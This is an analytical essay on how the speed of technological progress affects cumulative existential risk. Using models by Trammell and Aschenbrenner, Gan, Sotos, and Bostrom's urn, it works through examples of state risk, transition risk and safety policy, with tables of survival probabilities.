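With an exponent ζ of 2, humanity should speed up if state risk makes up more than half of today's rate and slow down if it makes up less. For other exponents above 1, the threshold is (ζ−1)/ζ. With an exponent of 1.1, speeding up lowers risk as long as state risk makes up more than about 9 percent of the rate. With an exponent of 3, state risk has to make up more than two-thirds.

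Small mistakes about the safest speed add little risk. In the middle row of the table, advancing at twice or half the safest speed raises cumulative risk from 0.2 to 0.25, which lowers the chance of survival from 82 to 78 percent. But at ten times or a tenth of the safest speed, cumulative risk is about 1 and the chance of survival is 36 percent.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the growth rate with the least risk is positive whenever there is any state risk. 2PM quotes this passage. They use a percentage growth rate, so to compare the two directly, we can treat each unit as a 1 percent improvement in technology, which makes v the growth rate in percent. The formula shows why the safest rate is positive. If a is above zero, however small, a/v grows without limit as v approaches zero. If technology advances slowly enough, humanity spends so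 long at dangerous levels that it almost certainly dies out before getting past them.

The safest speed can be positive but very low. Suppose that all of today's 0.2 percent came from speed-squared risk and that the only state risk came from nature. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural hazards cause human extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 per year. If a equals that upper limit, the safest speed would be about one-fortieth of the present one. The crossing would then take more than 4,000 years, and humanity's chance of surviving it would rise from 82 to 99 percent. The December 2025 paper's claim would be true in this case, but progress today would still be far too fast.

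The paper's abstract suggests that the safest rate may be high. Whether it is depends on the ratio of a to b, so we need evidence about both. The abstract also says that below the safest rate there is no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk, since faster growth improves both. Above that rate, people have to choose between growing richer sooner and being safer.

2PM goes too far in concluding from the paper that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". In the example, slowing down is safer whenever speed-squared risk accounts for more than half of the current rate. The real world may not meet this condition, but it isn't mathematically narrow.

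The answer is different if each step carries a fixed risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper about pacing AI development, divides the risk of irreversibly losing human control over AI into a state risk from operating the current AI model and a step risk from developing a more capable one. Without safety research, slower development increases the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. Going faster therefore always reduces the total risk, so no finite speed is best, but the total can never fall below the sum of the step risks.

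In Gan's illustrative scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, with state and step risk contributing equally. If developers halved their speed and learned nothing more about safety, the state part of the risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 percent. If they doubled their speed, the chance would fall to about 65 percent. These figures depend on assumed inputs. Gan considers slower development because it would give people more time for safety research.

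The same scenario shows why no single speed is likely to be best for a whole crossing. Waiting a month at the beginning adds about 0.002 to cumulative risk, but waiting a month near the end, when AI is far more capable, would add about 0.6 if nobody made safety progress in that time. A modeller who counts risk by level can find the safest speed for each level separately. In the 100-unit example, suppose the first 50 units have the risks in the second row of the table above and the last 50 have those in the fourth. The best constant speed is one unit a year, which gives an 82 percent chance of survival. Crossing the first half at two units a year and the second at half a unit a year raises that chance to 85 percent. To do this, people would need to know which half they were in and be able to change speed when they reached the second.

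### Slowing down and stopping for good

Slowing down delays the later steps, while stopping for good avoids them. In both cases, the world still faces the state risk of the technology levels where it spends its time. The next table compares stopping today with advancing at a tenth of the present speed, at which the 100-unit crossing takes a thousand years. In every row, the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year at the present speed.

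| Source of risk | Tenth of the speed: survival of the crossing | Stopping: survival for 1,000 years | Stopping: survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk only | 14 percent | 14 percent | Zero |
| Transition risk, exponent 1 | 82 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Transition risk, exponent 2 | 98 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Half state risk, half speed-squared risk | 36 percent | 37 percent | Zero |

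In the last row, the slow world and the stopped world have almost the same chance of lasting a thousand years. By then the slow world has finished the crossing, so if the other side is safe, its 36 percent chance of surviving the crossing is also its chance of surviving forever. The stopped world still faces the same 0.1 percent risk every year. Humanity would have done much better at the original speed, which gave it an 82 percent chance of getting across.

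Stopping removes all transition risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can also lower it. With an exponent of 1/2, cumulative risk over the 100-unit crossing is 0.2/√v. Slowing to a hundredth of the speed raises it from 0.2 to 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival.

These results are consistent because only the slow world attempts the crossing. At a hundredth of the speed, the yearly rate is only 0.02 percent, a tenth of today's, so the next century would be very safe. But the crossing takes 10,000 years, and the risk accumulates over that time.

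Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model uses an exponent of 1, so the speed of progress doesn't change the cumulative risk of reaching a given technology level. The decision about where to stop is therefore separate from the decision about how fast to get there. Society does best to stop at the level where the next step isn't worth the danger.

A temporary pause also leaves every step to be taken later. As Gan notes, it removes step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. In the mixed case, a ten-year pause at today's level therefore adds 0.01 to cumulative risk and lowers the chance of surviving the crossing from 82 to 81 percent. A pause can lower cumulative risk only if people use it to make the later years or steps safer.

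It isn't always obvious what would count as stopping. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a forum post that proposed making risk depend on how fast technology changes, also argues that knowledge alone does little harm. A civilisation that knew how to make nuclear weapons might be quite safe if it never built them, though the post calls this a speculative judgement. If it is right, halting research would not hold state risk steady, because factories could keep building dangerous technology that had already been invented, and more countries could acquire it. To stop at today's level, a society would have to limit the use of existing inventions as well as research into new ones.

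*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on technological risk, calls the choice between stasis and progress "a risk-risk tradeoff". It criticises the assumption that society would stay as it is if technology did, but accepts that progress may be more dangerous in a particular case. In the mixed model, too, either choice can be safer over a finite period. Stopping leaves a cumulative risk of a × t after t years, and is safer up to that date if continuing carries a greater risk. Over an unlimited period, any constant state risk makes catastrophe certain, so continuing is better if it offers even a small chance of reaching lasting safety.

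### Two misleading comparisons

A technological advance can raise the yearly hazard rate in the short run and still lower total risk, though people often confuse the two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and growing by 2 percent a year when a sudden advance takes the world ten years ahead. The rate immediately jumps to about 0.12 percent, and people living at the time would have good reason to feel less safe. But the world has skipped ten years of the hazard curve, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011. In their simulation, where richer societies later bring the rate down, this raises the chance of surviving forever from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

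The accelerated world is more dangerous each year until the hazard rate nears its peak. After that it is safer, because the decline in the hazard rate also comes ten years early. Someone who checked after five or ten years would see only the increase in risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same pattern in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, where faster growth raises the yearly risk but may reduce the number of risky years.

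When progress speeds up, the yearly rate can rise whether each step becomes safer or more dangerous. To tell which is happening, we have to compare the rate at the same technology level but at different speeds. The risk per step has fallen if the rate rises by a smaller proportion than the speed, and has grown if the rate rises by a larger proportion.

The other mistake is to compare paths that end at different technology levels and attribute the difference to speed. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, one participant noted that Aschenbrenner's graph compares faster growth with a baseline of slower growth. Both paths climb the same "risk mountain" and come down on the other side. The participant wondered whether a world at the foot of the mountain, with little risk at present, should climb at all if the peak was very high.

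We cannot answer that question with the change of variables, because it holds the range of technology levels fixed. Suppose that today's state risk is 0.01 percent a year, that climbing the mountain adds 2 to cumulative risk, and that the far side is perfectly safe. A world that climbs has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If it stays where it is, it has a 90 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and a 14 percent chance of surviving 20,000 years, but it is certain to perish eventually.

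Anyone who says that stopping is safer should therefore say until when, and anyone who says that progress is safer should say at what technology level they expect the danger to end. Stopping could also be temporary. If the world waited a thousand years and then advanced its technology, its chance of reaching safety would still be 12 percent, only about 1 percentage point lower than without the delay.

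## Matching the rule to actual dangers and to the evidence

A modeller has to base the speed exponent on the dangers themselves, because the mathematics alone does not determine it. Not all dangers follow the same rule.

### Two tests for a proposed rule

In the 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, a commenter posting as riceissa proposed two scenarios that can test any rule. If progress halts for a thousand years, does the yearly risk stay the same or fall? If centuries of progress happen overnight, does the risk from those centuries disappear or arrive with the technology?

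In the formula δ = f(A) × Ȧ^ζ, a leap is a crossing at unlimited speed, so its risk depends on whether ζ is less than, equal to or greater than 1.

| Speed exponent | Yearly risk during a halt | Risk added by an instant leap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | None |
| Between 0 and 1 | Zero | None |
| 1 | Zero | The same as a gradual crossing |
| Above 1 | Zero | Unlimited, so catastrophe is certain |

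The bottom row shows the problem with extrapolating. An exponent of 2 may describe what happens when research doubles its pace, but a modeller who applies it to a thousandfold increase assumes that almost nothing could survive such an increase.

Another commenter, Alex HT, replied in May 2020 that risk could depend partly on how quickly new technologies appear, but suspected that riceissa was imagining a halt during which safety research continued. In that case the yearly risk could fall in Aschenbrenner's model too. Using the halt as a test therefore requires holding safety work fixed, or the result will combine the effect of stopping new technology with the effect of further safety research.

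riceissa answered that the intuition rested on something simpler, which was that today's technology seemed unlikely to destroy humanity. Taking Ord's 19 percent for the century, and removing AI, most unforeseen dangers and some of the risk from engineered pandemics, left between 0.3 and 4 percent. A later halt would be more worrying if somebody had by then invented something dangerous. Trammell agreed that the hazard rate depends partly on "experiments that might go wrong". None of these replies took up the leap.

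For five much-discussed dangers, the tests come out differently:

| Danger | If progress stopped | If centuries of progress came at once | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Risk stays the same | No added risk, and perhaps new defences | Constant hazard, or falling state risk once defences exist |
| Standing nuclear arsenals | Risk stays about the same | Little added risk, unless new weapons upset the balance | Mostly state risk |
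| Spreading biotechnology | Risk stays or rises | Risk arrives and then persists | State risk, plus transition risk from new methods |
| First-of-a-kind experiments | Risk falls to zero | Risk arrives all at once | Transition risk |
| Advanced AI | Risk falls, perhaps not to zero | Risk arrives and may persist | State and transition risk together |

### Natural hazards

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews the evidence for each danger. Eruptions on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, happen between once every 60,000 years and once every 6 million years, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur near Earth once every 250 to 500 million years.

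Research does not change how often natural threats such as asteroids arise, but it can affect the outcome. Astronomers have identified the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and Ord puts the chance that one will hit Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Tracking asteroids only improves this estimate, but deflecting them would turn the hazard into a state risk that declines as technology advances.

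Nobody can measure the natural extinction rate directly, because humans have not gone extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead rules out any rate that would have given the genus *Homo* less than about a one in ten chance of surviving the 2 million years since it appeared. Since e^(−2.3) is about one in ten, the highest remaining rate is 2.3 divided by 2 million, or about 1 in 870,000 a year.

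The figure depends on how long we assume humanity has existed and how unlikely survival must be before we rule out a rate. If we count only the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed, the limit rises to 1 in 87,000. If we also rule out only rates that would have given us a one-in-a-million chance or less of surviving that long, it rises to 1 in 14,000. These are all upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The method also works if the rate varied over time, in which case the limit applies to its average.

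Even at the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, a thousand-year halt would add only about 0.1 percent to cumulative risk from nature. But the limit covers only hazards that are no worse now than they were for our ancestors. Modern travel, for example, could spread a natural disease further than it would once have gone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report the researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate leaves out how natural threats interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. For instance, a natural disaster could now disable power grids that people depend on.

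### Nuclear weapons, experiments and AI

Nuclear arsenals are mostly a state risk, but they show why a single technology index represents such risks crudely. Governments have cut the world total from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, while technology kept advancing. The danger depends on how many weapons governments keep and how they treat each other, and A determines neither. Arsenals also carry some transition risk, since a new technology might upset the balance between nuclear powers.

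Researchers disagree about how much of this risk is existential. One estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's review is that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while another research team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave the survivors far less able to deal with other threats.

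Experiments in particle physics are the clearest case of transition risk. Before the RHIC collider in New York began operating, physicists considered whether it could create something that would destroy the Earth, and estimates of the probability ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. That risk came from doubt about which physical theory is true. Repeating the collisions adds no danger if the laws of nature make them harmless, but even the first could be fatal if they don't. A modeller should therefore count the risk once for each move to unfamiliar conditions, not once for each run. Cosmic rays already collide at much higher energies without disaster, which is some evidence that the experiments so far were safe.

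For unrelated experiments, the natural exponent is 1, because running them in the same year doesn't change what each one does. The exponent would be higher if a small accident in one experiment could warn people not to try the next, because researchers who run both at once lose that warning.

AI combines both kinds of risk, as in Gan's model of developing and operating it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe another route to catastrophe, in which AI advances biology and other sciences faster than people learn to understand and govern them. The damage would then depend on the exponents for those fields.

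Surveys do not help with the choice of rule. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent of 2,778 AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent probability to AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. A total of 10 percent could come from a single dangerous step or from a century of running dangerous systems, and a modeller would draw opposite conclusions about speed from the two cases.

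A rule for the whole world therefore needs a constant term for nature as well as state and transition terms.

### Biotechnology and the number of people who can misuse it

Biotechnology also carries transition risk. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all existing life. Such bacteria might escape predators and the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Since they don't yet exist, a halt would avoid that danger completely. If someone made them and published the method, the danger would become a state risk.

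The other part of the danger comes from the spread of existing methods. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models it with two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or governments able to end a technical civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does so, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the yearly hazard is about E × P and the median lifetime of the civilisation is

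0.7 / (E × P) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median lifetime of 1,000 years then requires P to be no more than 0.035 percent for each leader. For biotechnology, he counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.6 million, of which at most 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If all 180,000 of these people could end civilisation and each had a one in 100 million chance of doing so per year, the median lifetime would be about 385 years.

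These are not estimates of present risk, since Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms today, and the method that would make them dangerous does not yet exist. His endpoint is also milder than existential catastrophe, because he counts a civilisation as dead once it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, and humanity could recover from that.

With fixed E and P, this is a constant hazard. Sotos then lets E grow by a fraction r each year, which shortens the median lifetime from L to

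ln(1 + rL) / r.

If L is 600 years and E grows by 1 percent a year, the new median is ln(7)/0.01, or about 190 years. By then there are seven times as many capable actors, so the yearly hazard is seven times as high. At 2 percent growth the median is about 130 years. Exponential growth becomes absurd over long periods, as Sotos warns, but the number of actors stays plausible here. A 600-year median could come from 11,600 actors, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million, and sevenfold growth would bring their number to only about 81,000.

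In an unfinished draft, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object that Sotos's main model keeps the number of actors fixed. They expect that number to double about every two years as equipment gets cheaper, and each actor's technology to become more dangerous too. Growth in the number of actors alone raises the cumulative chance of catastrophe from about 1 percent to 99 percent in ten years, a period they call a "dangerous decade". They use 2020 to 2030 as an illustration.

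That calculation multiplies the latest number of actors by all the years elapsed, as if every actor had been active from the start, and its growth rate doubles their number every 1.4 years instead of every two. If we correct both errors, start with one actor, and give each actor a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe within 20 years is 3 percent, not 99 percent. It still rises from 11 percent by year 24 to 98 percent by year 34.

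With the correction, there is therefore still a dangerous decade, but at a different date. Whether it happens depends on the number of actors continuing to double for 34 years, to about 130,000. Shovelain and Turchin suggest that the doubling might stop because a smaller disaster could halt technological growth before anyone was able to cause a larger one.

Experts disagree about how likely an engineered organism is to cause extinction. According to one analysis cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, it is extremely unlikely, while Ord gives it a 1 in 30 chance this century.

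### Risk that rises with time and risk that rises with speed

Sotos lets the number of dangerous actors grow over time, as a population might. Shovelain and Turchin tie that number to falling prices, and so to technological progress. The two models can look identical while progress is steady, but if progress accelerates, the number grows faster only in Shovelain and Turchin's model.

This example returns to the 100-unit crossing, at one unit of technology a year. The yearly risk starts at 0.12 percent, as it does with a 600-year median, and grows by 1 percent a year. The growth could have at least three causes. More people may learn existing methods each year, regardless of new advances. Each advance may let more people use those methods. Or the advances themselves may be dangerous, with each one riskier than the last. The results below assume that the danger ends when the crossing does.

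| Why the yearly risk rises | Yearly risk during a halt | Survival of the crossing at one unit a year | At two units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people learn existing methods each year | Keeps rising | 82 percent | 93 percent |
| Each advance makes the methods easier to use | Stays the same | 82 percent | 91 percent |
| Each advance is riskier than the last | Falls to zero | 82 percent | 82 percent |

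At the original speed, the three worlds are indistinguishable. Doubling the speed helps most when risk rises with calendar time, because the faster crossing ends before the last and most dangerous years of the slow one.

riceissa's first test therefore has a third possible answer, which is that risk goes up during a halt. Climate change may be an example. If technology stood still, people would go on burning fuel with the technology they had, and the concentration of carbon dioxide would keep rising. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention a model in which clouds break up at around 1,300 parts per million and add another 8°C of warming, though its authors stress the uncertainty. Neither f(A) nor Ȧ can represent a danger that builds up in this way. The modeller has to add the accumulated stock of carbon, or of trained people, as a separate variable.

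### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. He hypothesises that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of half of global output for more than a decade, so a black ball needn't cause an existential catastrophe.

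Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the urn to illustrate transition risk. The urn represents transition risk with an exponent of 1 if every draw has its own fixed chance of being black, but other readings of the urn lead to other exponents.

A later invention might be an antidote to an earlier one, as a vaccine is to an engineered virus. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote, and drawing the black ball before the antidote is fatal. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together in about 9 percent of cases, and the chance of disaster falls to about 45 percent. Drawing more balls at once therefore lowers the risk slightly, provided the antidote works as soon as someone invents it.

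Bostrom also allows for vulnerabilities that one invention creates and another removes. Suppose that the black ball, instead of being immediately fatal, adds a constant 1 percent a year to the hazard until the antidote is drawn. When the black ball comes first, the antidote follows after about 34 more draws on average. That adds about 0.34 to cumulative risk at one draw a year, and about 0.17 at two draws a year. The urn now represents state risk, so drawing faster reduces the total.

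Shovelain and Turchin mention a variant by David Manheim in which no single ball is black, but many grey ones together cause a catastrophe. If each grey ball adds a little to the yearly hazard for as long as it is out of the urn, this is also state risk. In that case, whether drawing faster helps depends on whether anything eventually makes the grey balls harmless.

Bostrom adds that the balls' textures might give a clue to their colour. Someone who draws slowly, rather than grabbing handfuls, has time to feel each ball and put a suspicious one back. If people did this, each draw would be riskier at higher speed and the exponent would be above 1. The urn can therefore illustrate any value of the exponent, so it is not evidence for any particular one.

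### Why steady growth hides the speed exponent

A natural next step would be to look at the past and see whether risk has followed the level of technology or its speed. Steady growth makes this impossible. Suppose that the danger of technology changes with its level by a power α (alpha), so that

δ = c × A^α × Ȧ^ζ,

where c is a fixed number. If technology grows at a constant percentage rate g, its speed is always g times its level, or Ȧ = gA. Substituting this gives

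δ = c × g^ζ × A^(α+ζ).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this substitution to carry their results about state risk over to transition risk. It also means that even from a perfect record of A and δ, we could work out only the sum α + ζ, but whether acceleration is dangerous depends on ζ alone.

Suppose that technology and the hazard rate have both grown by 2 percent a year for centuries, and that the hazard rate is now 0.1 percent. The exponents must then sum to 1, but many pairs do. If growth stays at 2 percent, cumulative risk from now until technology doubles is 0.05 for every such pair. The next table gives the outcomes if growth rises to 4 percent.

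| Level exponent α | Speed exponent ζ | Yearly rate today after the speed-up | Cumulative risk until technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 percent | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 percent | 0.05 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.4 percent | 0.1 |

All three rows fit the past equally well, but the same acceleration halves the risk in one and doubles it in another. A thousand more years of steady growth would not help the historian choose between them.

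### What could separate the two exponents

Taking logarithms of the last formula shows what kind of evidence would help:

ln δ = constant + (α + ζ) × ln A + ζ × ln g.

The speed exponent ζ appears on its own only in front of the growth rate, so estimating it requires the growth rate to vary. At a given technology level, doubling the growth rate multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ.

Booms and slumps change the speed of research while leaving the level of technology nearly the same. Some fields move quickly while others stand still, and laboratories with the same equipment work at different rates. If a laboratory doubles the number of new experiments it runs in a year, its exponent is about 1 if its accidents also double and about 2 if they quadruple. To estimate the exponent from such differences, researchers would have to allow for safety spending, since a busy year may also be a year with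 a bigger safety budget. They would also have to assume that speed affects catastrophes the same way it affects small accidents, which might be false.

Survival gives almost no information about the value of ζ. Suppose the world in the example above doubled its speed for ten years. Ignoring the slow upward drift in the hazard rate, its chance of surviving the decade would be 99 percent if ζ were 0, 98 percent if ζ were 1 and 96 percent if ζ were 2.

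The record is also short. If we apply the one-in-ten standard of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, we can rule out only average rates above about 2.8 percent a year. That limit is more than 20,000 times their limit for natural risk.

Survivor bias could also distort the evidence, because only survivors can look back. If intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, they will always find a long safe history behind them, even if most species like theirs died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limit. In one of their models, the ability to study one's own past arises by chance in a single step. Even if that step is extremely slow on average, the limit based on 200,000 years of survival rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The bias is small because, if extinction rates were very high, the few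 species that survived long enough to study their past would have reached that stage unusually early and would find a short history behind them.

The bias becomes severe only if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to develop, because they would then always see a long history behind them, however high the risk. They consider this implausible, since chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change. The bias affects the nuclear record less, because people capable of studying the danger already existed in 1945 and their existence did not depend on a long run of luck afterwards.

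Survivor bias is a bigger problem when researchers count near misses, which they have to do because survivors always observe zero existential catastrophes. Suppose two worlds each have ten false nuclear alarms in a decade. Each alarm has a 1 percent chance of starting a fatal war in the first world and a 20 percent chance in the second. The first world has a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade and the second an 11 percent chance, but survivors in both would count ten alarms and no war. To find out which world they lived in, they would have to work out how many safeguards had failed in each alarm and how many were left.

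## Adding society's response to risk

A model that fixes the hazard rate for each technology level in advance leaves out people's response to danger. If societies pay for more safety as they grow richer, extrapolating the past rise in risk will overstate the danger of future technology.

Richer people can be expected to pay more for an extra year of life, because extra consumption matters less to someone who already has plenty and a longer life is worth more to someone who lives well. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. Under one of his standard assumptions, doubling consumption would raise that ratio from 6 to 13. A year of life would then be worth about $1 million, so people twice as rich would pay about four times as much for it.

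Whether governments would act on this is a separate question. It helps to start with an ideal planner who does.

### A planner who can buy safety

In their December 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who decides at every moment how much of the world's potential consumption to give up for safety. They measure technology, A, by the most that people could consume. Actual consumption is

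C = A × x,

where x is the planner's choice, between 0 and 1. If x is 1, people consume everything they can. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth, either by spending it on protection such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous kinds of production.

The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

If policy stays the same, a 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard by about α percent. A 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent.

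The economists require α to be above zero, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. They require β to be above 1, which means that the first sacrifices reduce risk the most. They also require β to be greater than α. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β.

If β is greater than α, the hazard will fall in a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all its gains from technology into safety. Otherwise, the planner could prevent an eventual catastrophe only by driving consumption towards zero, which would itself destroy civilisation.

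The value of a year at consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ),

or the logarithm of C if γ (gamma) is 1. Gamma is the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption halves the value of one more unit if γ is 1, and quarters it if γ is 2. A consumption level of 1 is the point at which life is no better than death.

The planner maximises expected utility over all future years, discounting later years at a rate ρ (rho). The quantity v is the expected discounted value of civilisation's future, given that it has survived so far.

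| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Technology, or potential consumption | 2 at the start |
| g | Growth rate of technology | 2 percent a year |
| δ̄ | Scale of the hazard | 0.00012 |
| α | Effect of technology on the hazard | 1 |
| β | Effect of policy on the hazard | 2 |
| γ | Curvature of utility | 1.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate | 2 percent a year |

### Why risk rises and then falls

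Suppose the planner considers giving up 1 percent of consumption. The loss of utility is proportional to C^(1−γ). The gain is proportional to β × δ × v, because the hazard falls by β percent and each unit of hazard threatens a future worth v. The planner gives up nothing as long as

C^(1−γ) > β × δ × v.

Early on, people are poor and the hazard is low, so this condition holds. The planner leaves x at 1, and the hazard grows at the rate α × g, which is 2 percent a year in the simulation. Meanwhile the future becomes more valuable and, if γ is above 1, the left side shrinks. Eventually the two sides meet. From then on the planner keeps them equal by lowering x, so the hazard rate is

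δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v).

If γ is above 1, the hazard now falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

With the simulation's values, x eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, consumption grows by 0.8 percent and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent. A century after the turning point, people would give up about 70 percent of what they could consume, though they would still consume about twice as much as when they started. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against using their results to oppose regulation, because in their model faster growth improves safety partly by bringing severe regulation sooner.

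### Why gamma has to exceed 1

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls fast enough after the turning point. We can use the last formula to check whether it does.

If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year can be, however much people consume, so the value of the future can't exceed 1/(ρ(γ−1)), which is 100 in the simulation. Consumption grows exponentially, so C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially while v levels off. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, which keeps cumulative risk finite and makes survival possible.

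If γ is exactly 1, the numerator is always 1. Utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, so v grows linearly over time and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. As with the 0.1/n rule for successive centuries, this decline is so slow that catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) and v eventually grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a permanent positive level.

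Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of the curvature of utility from macroeconomics. Economists infer this curvature from how people save, invest and work at present incomes. The model requires the same curvature to hold at consumption levels many times higher than anyone has studied, so the evidence for a value above 1 is weaker than it looks.

Survival also requires technology to keep growing fast enough. If technology grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, survival would be possible at the simulation's values only if k were above 5. Adding the same amount of technology every year (k = 1) would make catastrophe certain even under the planner's best policy.

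### The simulation and a ten-year leap

The simulation can be read as starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is roughly the present. The economists chose inputs that give a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year today, in line with the Stern Review, and that make the hazard's rise and fall easy to see on a graph. They also chose the inputs so that the hazard would start to fall around year 100, which means the peak 25 years from now is an assumption rather than a forecast.

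Today, the simulated planner would lose about twice as much by giving up 1 percent of consumption as it would gain in safety, so it does nothing. The hazard peaks at almost 0.2 percent a year and then declines. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. Only about 0.035 of that comes before the peak. The rest comes during the decline, when the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year and takes about 170 years to halve, so any time of perils would last for centuries.

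The ten-year leap described earlier skips years in which the hazard would have started at 0.1 percent and grown by 2 percent a year. Adding up the hazard over those years gives

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 = 0.011.

Removing this much cumulative risk multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, raising it from 65 to 65.7 percent.

The planner makes no sacrifices in the skipped years, so better policy in those years adds nothing to the leap's benefit. Policy matters because it later makes the hazard decline. Without that decline, the chance of surviving forever would be zero with or without the leap.

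A gradual acceleration can reduce risk more than a sudden jump can. If people expect faster growth, they value the future more, and a planner who already spends on safety will spend more even before the growth arrives. The extra spending lowers the hazard at each technology level, and the acceleration also shortens the time humanity spends there.

A more patient planner would also be safer. Long after the turning point, a 10 percent higher technology level lowers the hazard in every later year by about 2 percent, while dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 percent. The technology increase has the larger effect only if γ exceeds 2 + α/(β−α), which is 3 at the simulation's values. Someone who accepts those values and wants to reduce long-run risk therefore has more reason to make governments patient than to make them richer.

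### How policy shifts the speed threshold

So far the hazard in this model has depended on the level of technology. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply it by the speed of progress raised to the speed exponent:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β.

If policy does not change, acceleration raises cumulative risk when ζ is above 1, as the change of variables showed. But a planner who is already paying for safety will respond to the extra danger by lowering x. Allowing for this response, the hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power

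ζ × (γ−1)/(β+γ−1).

At the simulation's values this is ζ/5. A brief acceleration now lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ/5 is below 1, so the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5. The general formula for the new threshold is

1 + β/(γ−1).

Suppose ζ is 2 and progress doubles its speed for a short time. With no response, the yearly hazard would quadruple and each step would be twice as dangerous. The planner instead cuts consumption by 43 percent while the acceleration lasts. The yearly hazard then rises by only about 32 percent, and since there are twice as many steps a year, the risk of each step falls by about a third. A real society might not give up that much consumption to make faster research safe.

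A higher γ makes long-run survival possible, but it also lowers the threshold. If γ is 3, the threshold is only 2. When utility is sharply curved, each further cut in consumption hurts much more than the last, so the planner responds to a sudden danger with a smaller cut.

The higher threshold applies only once the planner has started spending on safety. In the simulation, that happens 25 years from now, so today's threshold is 1. The model also limits the possible values of ζ, because survival without a collapse in consumption now requires β > α + ζ. If β is 2, ζ can be 2 only if α is negative, meaning that more advanced steps are safer than earlier ones taken at the same speed. A ζ close to 5 would require α to be below about −3.

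The result also depends on one safety effort covering many experiments at once. Suppose two dangerous experiments each last one period, and halving the risk of either requires halving consumption while it runs. People have to halve their consumption for two periods if researchers run the experiments one after the other, but get the same protection by halving it for only one if the experiments run together. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, since it reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way by the same proportion.

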